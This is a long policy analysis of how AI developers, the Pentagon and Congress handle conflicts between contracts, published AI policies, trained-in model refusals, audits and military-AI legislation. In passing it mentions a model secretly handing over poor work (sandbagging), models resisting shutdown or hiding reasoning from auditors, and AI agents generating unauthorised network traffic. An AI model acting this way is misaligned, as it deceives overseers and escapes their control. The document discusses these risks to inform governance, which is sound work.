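Still, the consequences of abandoning a published commitment are sometimes serious enough to deter a company. On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That week it gave up its promise to pause but kept its two restrictions on military use, at the risk of billions of dollars. It could have rewritten either. But the restrictions were short and specific, and by then the press, senators and employees at several companies were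 watching to see whether Anthropic would drop them. The pause depended on technical thresholds that even Anthropic found ambiguous, so hardly any outsiders could have told when the company was breaking its promise. A promise seems more likely to last if outsiders can tell at once when the company has broken it.

### Principles built into the model

Companies also train principles into their models, and these principles keep working even on a classified network that the developer can't see. They are also harder to withdraw than principles published on a web page, because removing a trained refusal usually requires changing or replacing the model.

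In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It reasons that people who seize power this way have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary.

That may reassure a citizen, but it gives a defence ministry reason to worry. The ministry didn't write the principles and can't read them in the model's weights. It can only test the model and hope that the tests resemble the emergency in which the model will be needed. It also can't be sure that the model will tell a lawful order from an illegitimate one. The D.C. Circuit treated this sort of training as a way of manipulating the product. A usage policy looks much less threatening to officials, because they can read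 all of it and know that software won't enforce it in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic's constitution partly addresses some of these worries by telling Claude to refuse openly and not to hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best. An open refusal is a nuisance, but a commander can turn to another tool or a human analyst. Hidden underperformance would be much closer to the sabotage that officials said they feared.

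In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and allowed six weeks for public comment. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must never hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the shutdown rule but ask who would have the power to shut a model down. On a classified network, the customer has that power. A model that always accepts correction is therefore safer for an army to rely on, but it offers less protection to anyone the army might misuse it against.

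Governments have also begun to treat these texts as evidence about what they are buying. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers can help show compliance by disclosing the written specifications for a model's behaviour, so a document a company wrote voluntarily can affect whether it wins a contract. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

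Those are also the systems where the published rules may not apply. Anthropic wrote its published constitution for its general-access models and said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov, which it built for the military, had its own training for classified work, and the company hasn't published a separate version of the constitution for it.

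## Priority rules: deciding in advance which obligation prevails

A company can find that no single action satisfies its defence contract, its published policy and a state safety law. A priority rule decides in advance which obligation prevails. Some of these rules come from law, and companies and agencies can write others into their contracts.

### The default order and its gaps

American law ranks a company's obligations roughly as follows:

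1. The Constitution prevails over statutes, and valid federal statutes prevail over conflicting state ones.
2. A binding order prevails over contracts and policies if a statute authorises it.
3. A court judgment binds the parties until a higher court reverses or suspends it. If it holds an official's order unlawful, the judgment prevails over the order.
4. A contract binds the company unless it requires something illegal.
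5. A company policy comes last, because the company can usually change it alone.

This is enough for simple conflicts. If a customer's contract obliges a company to conceal a data breach that a statute requires it to report, the company must report it.

The priority order is less useful when people dispute whether an official's command is valid, because the company usually has to respond before a court can decide. The rule for court orders is strict. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had disobeyed an injunction. It held that they should have asked a court to lift the injunction before disobeying it, and it did not decide whether the injunction was constitutional.

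A company that disobeys an official can often argue at its trial that the order was invalid, but Congress can remove that defence. During the Second World War, Congress gave people 60 days to challenge a price control through a special procedure. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had not used it.

A company is therefore usually safer obeying an order and suing at once, provided it can later undo the effects of obeying. Anthropic, for example, could switch Fable back on after the June export-control order. But if officials order a company to analyse people's private messages, they will still know what they read even if the company wins in court a year later. In that case, the company should ask a court to suspend the order before it complies.

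The default order also doesn't settle which of two valid contracts prevails when they conflict. A contract doesn't prevail merely because the customer is a government, and whichever customer the company lets down can claim damages. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause would have made the company responsible if the AI developer behind its tool broke any of the government's terms. But the company's only agreement with that developer was a standard online contract that it couldn't negotiate. A company in this position may break whichever contract costs less to break, even if that contract matters more to the public.

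A statute can also move a company policy from the bottom of the order of priority to near the top, as California's law on safety frameworks does. That law yields to a federal contract that strictly conflicts with it, so a framework may prevail over a contract with a bank but not over one with the Pentagon.

### Which document prevails

A government contract usually includes several documents, such as a schedule of what the agency is buying, standard clauses and the supplier's licence. The licence may incorporate a usage policy through a link. An order-of-precedence clause ranks these documents. The traditional federal clause for commercial products puts the schedule first and the licence several places lower.

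GSA used this ranking in its March draft by declaring its AI clause part of the schedule. The clause would therefore have prevailed over the licence and any policy in it. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that it would even have overridden terms of sale the government had already accepted.

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause overrides supplier terms such as "click-wrap" and "browse-wrap" agreements, which a user accepts by clicking a button or just by using a website. An official who clicks "I agree" on a supplier's site therefore doesn't give up anything the clause guarantees.

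Some supplier terms fail even without such a clause. Officials can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so a licence can't make an agency cover a supplier's legal losses without limit. GSA's standard terms have also traditionally barred suppliers from making material changes to their licences after an award. A supplier that adds a ban on surveillance to its usage policy during such a contract probably can't enforce the ban against the agency.

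Suppliers do better under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, whose general rule favours standard commercial licences. Under the rewritten text in the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies generally may not require further rights "except as mutually agreed to by the parties". But the rule covers only licences that are consistent with federal law and "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". An agency that wants a model for every lawful purpose can say that a licence that bans some uses doesn't satisfy its needs. The rule therefore gives the supplier a good opening position in negotiations but doesn't guarantee that it can keep its policy.

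Clause numbers in old templates may be out of date, because the government began rewriting the FAR in 2025. It issued the new part on commercial purchases on 14 August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *The FAR Part 12 Rewrite* (2025). Agencies adopted the new text through class deviations. Tenaglia's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12* covers the Pentagon's commercial purchases, and GSA issued a deviation for the part on ending contracts. Formal rulemaking came afterwards, and a proposed rule in the Federal Register also covers the part on ending contracts.

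GovWin IQ's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* records that some clauses disappeared. Others kept their numbers, but their wording changed. AT&T's *EIS Section I Contract Clauses*, a list from a federal contract, includes one of these.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for commercial software | FAR 12.212 | FAR 12.107 |
| Clause applying various statutes to commercial purchases | 52.212-5 | Deleted |
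| Order of precedence in contracts that use the government's uniform format | 52.215-8 | Same number, with a version dated November 2025 |
| Ending contracts | FAR part 49 | Same part, rewritten |
| GSA's clause on AI | None | GSAR 552.239-7001 |

New clauses don't automatically apply to existing contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) approved GSA's rewritten rules, under which a contracting officer may add a new clause to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration". In contract law, consideration means something given in return, so a supplier that accepts new terms during a contract can ask for a higher price or a concession.

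### Notice and escalation

An agency can't apply any of these rankings to a change it hasn't heard about. GSA's final clause requires seven-day notice of weakened guardrails, but that notice can arrive after the change. A supplier apparently has to report a new refusal only if it degrades the model's performance, although an agency may care more about a new refusal than about a weaker filter.

The March draft had a better mechanism. Before replacing a model, suppliers would have had to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use it alongside the new one, for 30 days if the new one was a major version and 15 if it was minor. Agencies could have tested the new model for new refusals while they still had one that worked. A supplier can offer this overlap voluntarily, and can promise that changes to its usage policy won't affect a current contract unless the agency agrees.

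When the two sides disagree about a use, an escalation ladder specifies who must talk to whom and by when. A simple one might have three steps:

1. Within five working days, the contracting officer and the supplier's account manager write down the proposed use and the contract term each side relies on.
2. Within 15 days, the two chief lawyers exchange legal opinions, using cleared lawyers if the work is secret.
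3. Within 30 days, a deputy secretary and the supplier's chief executive either agree or start an orderly exit.

The contract should identify these officials by office, so that the arrangement still works when staff change. It should also bar the government's negotiator from assessing whether the supplier is a security risk, as Emil Michael did in 2026.

The parties also need a rule for what happens while a dispute is pending. The usual federal disputes clause requires a contractor to keep performing, which doesn't help if the dispute is about what the contractor must do. For a model, the simplest rule is to keep using the version the agency has already tested, with its refusals unchanged, until the dispute process ends.

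A supplier with an ordinary procurement contract can also pursue a dispute legally, by making a claim to the contracting officer and then appealing the decision to a specialist board or the Court of Federal Claims. The statute that provides for this process generally doesn't cover "other transactions" such as Anthropic's 2025 award, so those agreements have to set out how the parties will settle disputes.

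### Leaving without further penalty

The government can normally end a contract "for convenience", without proving that the supplier did anything wrong. It pays for completed work and the reasonable costs of closing out the work, but not for lost profits. The supplier has no matching right to end the contract unless it negotiates one.

Ending a contract "for cause" is harsher because it means the supplier failed. Will reported that GSA's final clause caps what the supplier then owes for decommissioning at 25 per cent of the affected order, which would be $1 million on a $4 million order.

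A transition clause sets how long the old model stays available and what help the supplier gives. In 2026, the Department of War allowed 180 days to remove Claude, a sensible starting point for a deeply embedded model. Agencies can switch more easily if they can take their data with them. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to let agencies export their prompts, documents and conversation histories in open formats.

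An exit right adds a promise that neither side will punish the other for leaving. The government might agree that declining a listed use isn't a breach, won't count against the supplier in later bids and isn't in itself evidence of a security risk. In return, the supplier could promise not to withdraw a model in use during the notice period, which would address the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might quit in the middle of an operation.

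Such a clause wouldn't stop officials from designating the supplier if they found real evidence of sabotage. Courts don't read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms, and a contracting officer can't give away a power that Congress gave to the secretary. But the clause would show that the department knew about the supplier's limits and once accepted them, which would make a sudden finding of danger harder to defend.

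The rules on debarment, which bars a company from federal contracts, could be a model for fair treatment. Under the procedure that Koses approved, a company gets notice, 30 days to respond and the records behind the proposed debarment, though officials can withhold some. If it disputes important facts, it can usually get a hearing and cross-examine witnesses. Industry Trade Associations argued that the department had in effect debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires. If an agency can turn a contract dispute into a risk finding this way, they wrote, the system Congress built "protects no one". Only Congress can fully prevent this, for instance by providing that an openly disclosed contract limit is not a supply chain risk.

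### Separate models, subsidiaries and resellers

A company can avoid some conflicts by giving the government a separate product or dealing with the government through a separate business, but either arrangement usually takes away someone's ability to ask questions.

The public can't test a separate government model such as Claude Gov, and the company's published rules may not describe it accurately. The company could restore some accountability by publishing which of its general rules don't apply to the government version.

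A subsidiary can hold the contract and the security clearance, and employ the cleared staff. Google created Google Public Sector for government customers in 2022. When a subsidiary does the work, the parent's directors may know less about it, and someone with a legal claim can normally reach only the subsidiary's assets. A subsidiary gives the parent less protection against regulators and angry officials. California counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large enough for its full safety rules, and GSA officials who propose a debarment must list the contractor's affiliates as possible targets.

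When an agency buys AI through a reseller, the developer may not know that it is supporting a federal contract, as Pullin and colleagues observed about GSA's June draft. The final clause holds the reseller responsible and passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued for such a rule, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

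This spares developers from duties they can't perform. But if a reseller runs a model entirely on its own servers, the developer apparently has no duties under the clause, even though only the developer knows how it trained the model to refuse requests. An agency that wants to know why the model refused a request would have to ask the reseller, which may not know.

### Can contracts carry public duties?

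Public bodies have duties that most companies don't, such as giving people fair hearings and respecting constitutional rights. Jody Freeman argued in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) that governments can pass such duties on to the private firms they hire, which accept them as a condition of getting the work. Freeman called this "publicization".

The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, restricts what federal agencies may do with personal records, and an agency that hires a company to run a system of such records must apply the restrictions to the company. GSA's March draft would have similarly required AI suppliers to keep their staff from reading government data unless it was strictly necessary, and to log each time someone did.

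Agencies can also use contracts to avoid public duties. Gillian Metzger warned in *Privatization as Delegation* (2003) that governments could escape constitutional limits by giving power to private firms that those limits barely restrict. For example, an agency can buy location records from a broker instead of getting a warrant.

Contracts can also let officials make policy with less debate. The main federal rulemaking statute exempts contracts, although a separate procurement law requires public comment on many new clauses. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA first released its AI clause outside ordinary rulemaking, through the process for updating its standing contracts. GSA initially allowed only two weeks for comments but later gave industry more time.

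Freeman's approach depends on someone enforcing the duty. That works when the agency wants the supplier to meet the duty, as it usually does with the security of its own data. But an agency has no reason to enforce a privacy term against a supplier that is helping it get around privacy law. The people whose data the agency is using could enforce the term if the contract clearly gave them that right, but federal contracts seldom do.

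### A worked example

Suppose a federal benefits agency has bought phone location records for two million people to find claimants who secretly live with a partner. The AI model it uses refuses to work out who lives with whom, because the AI company trained it not to track people. The agency's programme manager emails the company and asks it to remove the refusal within ten days.

The contract allows any lawful use. The supplier's published policy forbids tracking people without their consent and makes no exception for governments. The supplier is a large Californian developer, so state law requires it to follow its safety framework. The contract is worth $20 million a year to the supplier, which has $10 billion in revenue. An investor with 3 per cent of the shares objects to risking the contract.

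The company could work through the request in eight steps:

1. Identify the power invoked. The email cites the contract and no statute, so the agency is acting as a customer.
2. Test its validity. A programme manager normally can't change a federal contract, so the company asks for a request from the contracting officer and for the agency's legal opinion. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. It hasn't decided whether an agency may buy similar records, so the legality of the programme is uncertain.
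3. Check the contract. The agency may use the model for any lawful purpose, but the contract doesn't promise a different model. The agency tested this version and accepted it with the refusal in place, so the company doesn't breach the contract by leaving it alone.
4. Check published commitments. The usage policy can't bind the agency, because the contract prevails over it, but the company would be breaking its word to the public. The safety framework covers catastrophic risks and doesn't mention benefit claims. Retraining could still affect it, since safeguards built in during training are hard to separate, as Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out. The company would have to check that removing one refusal hadn't weakened others.
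5. Decide who decides. The agency decides whether to run the programme, and a court can decide whether it is lawful. The company decides whether to build another model. Because that would contradict a published rule, the chief executive should make the decision and tell the board. The investor can complain but has no right to decide.
6. Record the request, the legal opinions, the decision and the reasons for it.
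7. Disclose the decision to the agency in writing. California needs no report, because there has been no safety incident, and 0.2 per cent of revenue is unlikely to matter to a reasonable investor.
8. Comply or leave. The company declines to retrain the model, continues to supply the tested version and offers 90 days of help in moving this task to another product. The agency can accept that or end the contract.

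The company could also have agreed to retrain the model, since no statute or judgment clearly forbids it. The published policy decides the matter only because nothing ranked above it in the default order does. If the company had wanted to agree, it should have changed the policy openly before delivering the new model.

The fifth step divides responsibility much as Wang (2026) proposes in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. Wang argues that a developer should limit what its models can do, while the organisation using a model should decide on particular actions because it bears the consequences. This makes sense for a bank that would lose its own money. In the example, though, a mistake would mostly harm the claimants, and the agency may be immune from their lawsuits. Wang's reasoning therefore gives the agency less authority than it first seems to. It also implies that the claimants should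 be heard, which neither the contract nor the procedure ensures.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row changes a single fact in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed fact | New result |
|---|---|
| The contract promises that the supplier will remove refusals on request | The company must retrain the model or break the contract. If it retrains, it must correct its published policy |
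| The supplier added the refusal in an update last month, without notice | It should restore the version that the agency tested |
| A court has ruled the programme unlawful | The any-lawful-use term no longer covers the programme, and the company should refuse to help |
| The published policy exempts government customers | The company can agree without breaking its word, so it must decide whether the programme is right |
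| Retraining would weaken a safeguard that the framework requires | The company can't release the new model until it restores the safeguard or openly amends the framework |
| The contract provides 40 per cent of revenue | The company may still refuse, but it probably has to tell investors about the dispute |
| The investor can elect most of the directors | The investor can replace the board and get the decision it wants, within the law |
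| The agency issues an order under a statute that penalises refusal | The company must obey or go to court, whatever its policy says |

California's exception for conflicting federal contracts probably wouldn't help the agency if retraining weakened a required safeguard. The contract doesn't require retraining, so the company can comply with both the contract and state law by leaving the model unchanged. A contract that did require retraining by a fixed date might create the strict conflict that the exception covers.

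The statutory order is the hardest case. The company could argue, as it might under the Defense Production Act, that it doesn't sell a model without the refusal and that officials can't use the statute to demand a new product. It should ask a court to suspend the order before it starts training the new model, because withdrawing the model later wouldn't erase what the agency had learned about two million people. If the court refused, the company would have to obey while it appealed. Its exit right wouldn't help, because a supplier can't end a binding order by giving notice.

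## Outside checks: auditors, legislators and inspectors

The company in the worked example could read the agency's request, ask for its legal opinion and answer in writing. In classified work, the company might never learn what the agency was doing, and a forum can't judge conduct it doesn't know about. When a military uses a model in secret, the supplier, the public and most of Congress may not know, and nearly everyone who does may work for the military.

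### Who can see what

American law gives several watchdogs a partial view of secret programmes, and a contract can add others.

| Who | What they can see | What limits their view | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's inspector general | Most of the department's records, including secret ones | The secretary can halt an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans, but must give Congress the reasons | Report, recommend changes, refer crimes to prosecutors |
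| Armed services and intelligence committees | Secret briefings, budgets and reports | They depend heavily on what officials tell them | Cut funding, change the law, issue subpoenas |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Contracts, spending and test results | It can't sue for records that the president classes as foreign intelligence | Report to Congress |
| Cleared outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The department decides who gets access | Give or refuse a favourable opinion |
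| Company staff on site | How the model behaves, and perhaps what officers ask it | They can't tell uncleared colleagues | Alert cleared managers or an inspector general |

Of these overseers, the inspector general can see the most but has little job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. Congressional committees are harder to remove, but for the most sensitive programmes the law lets the department inform only a handful of their leaders, who may not be allowed to consult anyone with technical knowledge.

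Even a watchdog with full access to the department would lack information it needed. Military investigators can find out how officers used a model, but they know little about how the company trained it, and the company knows little about how officers used it. After the strike on the school in Minab, the military could interview the people involved, but Amodei didn't know what part Claude had played, if any. Working out why a model misread an image would require both the military's logs and the developer's test results.

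### Auditing the developer

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to check the developer's half. Independent experts would use confidential information to verify what a company claims about safety and security, much as accountants check a company's books on behalf of investors who never see them. The auditors would examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of a model, for instance in cyberattacks;
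- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm the user or somebody else;
- theft of a model or of users' data;
- social effects, such as addiction to AI.

For each kind, auditors would test the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would study the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could interview staff and read records of its decisions. Because models change often, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

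The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best audits today, in which auditors rely largely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4.

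The government has argued in court that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. If nobody can yet carry out a Level 4 audit, no supplier can fully dispel that fear, which is a problem for the government's argument.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because companies shouldn't audit themselves and governments may lack the necessary expertise, staff and speed. Another reason to prefer them is that a government isn't an impartial inspector of a supplier it depends on or is in a dispute with. When the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about Fable in June, an independent report would have helped outsiders judge who was right.

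Private auditors have a conflict of interest too, since the company they audit usually pays them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It would also create a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accountants after Enron, and the government would approve its standards. These safeguards will matter soon, because Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

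### An audit that stops at the classified network

Suppose a company's public chatbot is fairly harmless, and the company's greatest risk comes from a version that runs on a classified military network and recommends targets. An auditor at the company's headquarters can read the training records, interview the engineers and, if she has a clearance, test a copy of the military version. But she can't see which targets the deployed version has recommended or how often officers accept its recommendations without checking them. Her report could be honest and favorable but still leave out the system most likely to kill someone.

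Brundage and colleagues call this sort of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor treats part of a company as if it were the whole. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI, with particularly strong requirements for defence. Besides binding the supplier, a contract for a classified deployment would have to require the department to admit a cleared auditor. She could give her full report to the company's cleared directors and the armed services committees. Her public summary should at least say that it doesn't cover classified work.

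The department would have reasons to refuse. Giving more people access to secrets increases the risk of leaks, and few generals would want a private firm to evaluate their targeting. The department might more readily accept an inquiry led by the inspector general, who would hire the auditor as a technical expert. The same team would then have both the military's logs and the developer's records.

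Even a narrow audit could have helped in February, by confirming before anyone went to court that Anthropic couldn't disable Claude during an operation.

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. This would greatly improve outside checks on most of the companies' work. But Anthropic's employees couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so evaluators with the same access couldn't either.

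### Who can say no?

An auditor can criticise a system but not switch it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* that someone outside the company should be able to switch it off, and they propose three measures.

The company would name a person responsible for every consequential decision. Before acting, it would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would get a summary of this record, while an outside supervisor, whom the company neither pays nor controls, would read all of it and have the power to stop a system.

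The company would also publish two "clocks", one for how long it takes to build a system and one for how long it takes to check it. If a company builds a new model in four weeks but needs ten to check it, it must either wait or release models it hasn't finished checking. Checking can be slow even when there are warning signs. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July.

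Rosenbacke and colleagues want answers that a communications department couldn't write. Each answer must give a name, a date and a number, and identify a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They would accept an admission that the company has never stopped anything.

For now, they ask companies only to publish this information, which any company could do alone. They concede that this is only a start, because publication doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and outsiders can stop a system only if a contract or law gives them that power. They defend starting this way with a survey of fifty older safeguards, such as referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. Almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is encouraging, but the survey includes only safeguards that caught on, so it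 can't show how many similar first steps failed.

The proposal is harder to apply to classified work. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the content of a decision record but never its existence, whereas militaries keep the existence of some programmes secret. A company might address this by publishing only yearly totals. The larger difficulty is that once the military has installed a model on its own network, it controls whether the model keeps running. The company's named executive can answer for delivering the model, but only an officer can answer for its continued use, so the department needs a named person too.

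### Reports to the Pentagon and reports from it

The bill that Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 concentrates on the companies. According to Vincent, it would apply to those with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department, subject to some other conditions. As well as reporting their models' misbehaviour, they would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their models' weights. They would have:

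- 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they know it is material;
- 90 days at most between certifications that their information is still accurate and complete.

These duties are useful, and the 90-day certification would make it harder for a company to file a reassuring document once and forget it. But all the duties Vincent describes make companies answer to the Pentagon, such as by reporting a stolen model within three days, and none makes the Pentagon answer to anyone else. For example, the department wouldn't have to tell Congress that it had relied on a supplier's model to choose a target that turned out to be a school.

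Gillibrand had already introduced a bill that goes further. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) sets similar deadlines for suppliers, but also gives the secretary seven days to report each incident to the armed services committees, including incidents the department discovers itself. Before the department first used AI in a "high-consequence" way, such as supporting decisions about lethal targets, a senior official would have to approve the use in writing after testing and legal review. The committees would normally get 15 days' notice, with a summary of the tests and the identities of the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the department could notify them up to 48 hours after the first use.

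The approving official could be an under secretary. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* what the law would achieve if Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, could sign the approvals. Suppliers might have a similar worry, because they would send their incident reports to him, and a company in a contract dispute with him would be giving him evidence of its own failures. Notifying Congress reduces both problems, since the committees could compare his decisions with the test results and question him about them.

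### Limits in statute

Both of Anthropic's restrictions have counterparts in bills before Congress. Gillibrand's June bill would bar the department from developing or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions. One exception would let a supervised system defend a base against a sudden mass attack by shooting at objects such as missiles and drones, provided an operator can intervene. This largely answers Michael's question about drone swarms and is more precise than a supplier's general ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Responsible Statecraft reports that the secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution of approval for a fully autonomous weapon outside the exceptions.

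The bill's surveillance section would bar the department from using AI to track Americans in the United States, map their contacts, give them threat scores or build files on them. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for specific threats to the department and for people who consent. The department also couldn't analyse purchased data mainly to get around legal protections. The section would cover the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department, but not the FBI or the immigration agencies. As in OpenAI's contract, the limits depend partly on the department's purpose, so they might not cover accidental profiling.

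Other bills are simpler. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would prohibit using AI to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, to spy on people in the United States without a legal basis, or to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say and require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, Gizmodo reported. In the House, a bipartisan bill would write the Pentagon's existing policy on human judgment into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

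Writing an existing policy into law stops a president from changing it without Congress. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that Trump in June ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI. Until then, Congress had mostly asked to be informed. The Pentagon can still waive its safeguards on autonomous weapons, but last year's defence act requires it to tell the defence committees when it does and explain which weapon is involved, why and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

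Some of the new bills have similar gaps. Slotkin's bill would let the secretary waive the limit on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", and it doesn't define "appropriate" human judgment, which González called a loophole. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather require Congress to vote to allow a weapon than let the executive branch exempt itself.

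A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out much of what AI does in war, since these weapons are, as Just Security points out, only one of the military uses of AI that can affect civilians. If a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, as Petraeus believes, a rule that only required a human decision would have changed nothing. Gillibrand's testing and approval rules would still have applied to an AI system that supported the targeting.

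### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Any of these limits would most likely become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set military policy and authorise spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December. That text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

The negotiators had started from two quite different bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June version would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. It would also have the head of GAO study the department's use of nondisclosure agreements and its protections for whistleblowers. That study could matter for the few people who know about a secret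 use of AI and want to report it.

The House was more interested in speed. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary of its bill, promises faster development of autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, and the Senate failed to bring its own to the floor, according to POGO, a group that monitors government waste and abuse.

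The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the House's copy of the negotiated text, includes a pilot programme on automated tools for protecting data in AI systems and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. These provisions concern security and performance, not what the military may do with AI. The Senate committee's prohibitions on certain uses will bind the department only if they are in the text that the president signs, so suppliers can't treat them as law yet.

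### Could legislation replace suppliers' restrictions?

Rozenshtein argues that legislation would still apply after a change of supplier, address the complaint about unelected executives, and give commanders the same rules for every model. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the military to be ambitious with AI but wants Congress to "set the rules of the road".

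One objection is that Congress is slow. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) said "Congress is behind" when she introduced her bill in March, and nearly nine months later the bill still wasn't law. In that time, the department made agreements with eight AI suppliers and fought a war in which it used AI to help choose targets. According to Brookings, law professor Ashley Deeks thinks rivalry with China may delay regulation further. She also expects constitutional arguments over how far Congress can restrict the president's direction of the military.

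Enforcement is the other weakness. Since 1982, the Nunn-McCurdy Act has required the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapons programme goes over budget, and then to cancel it, restructure it or certify it again. POGO says the act has been "poorly enforced", although cost overruns are much easier to detect than secret surveillance. Courts may not help either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was monitoring them or was about to.

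Congress can apply pressure if its members want to. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill would restrict officials' travel until they met certain requirements. A similar provision could stop the secretary's travel until the department had delivered its AI incident reports. Restricting travel would work better than a fine, because the department would pay a fine with public money.

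A supplier's restrictions can make a statute easier to enforce. If the contract repeats a legal limit on surveillance, the supplier can object to a violation as a breach of contract, even when the people under surveillance can't prove it. The supplier would still need staff or an auditor with access to detect the violation.

Suppliers could also write some restrictions so that they expire when Congress legislates on the same use. This would suit a ban on domestic surveillance, where the main question is what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. It would be less suitable for a restriction imposed because a model is unreliable, since a law permitting autonomous weapons wouldn't make the model reliable enough to control one. An auditor could check whether the model had become reliable enough for the supplier to lift that restriction.
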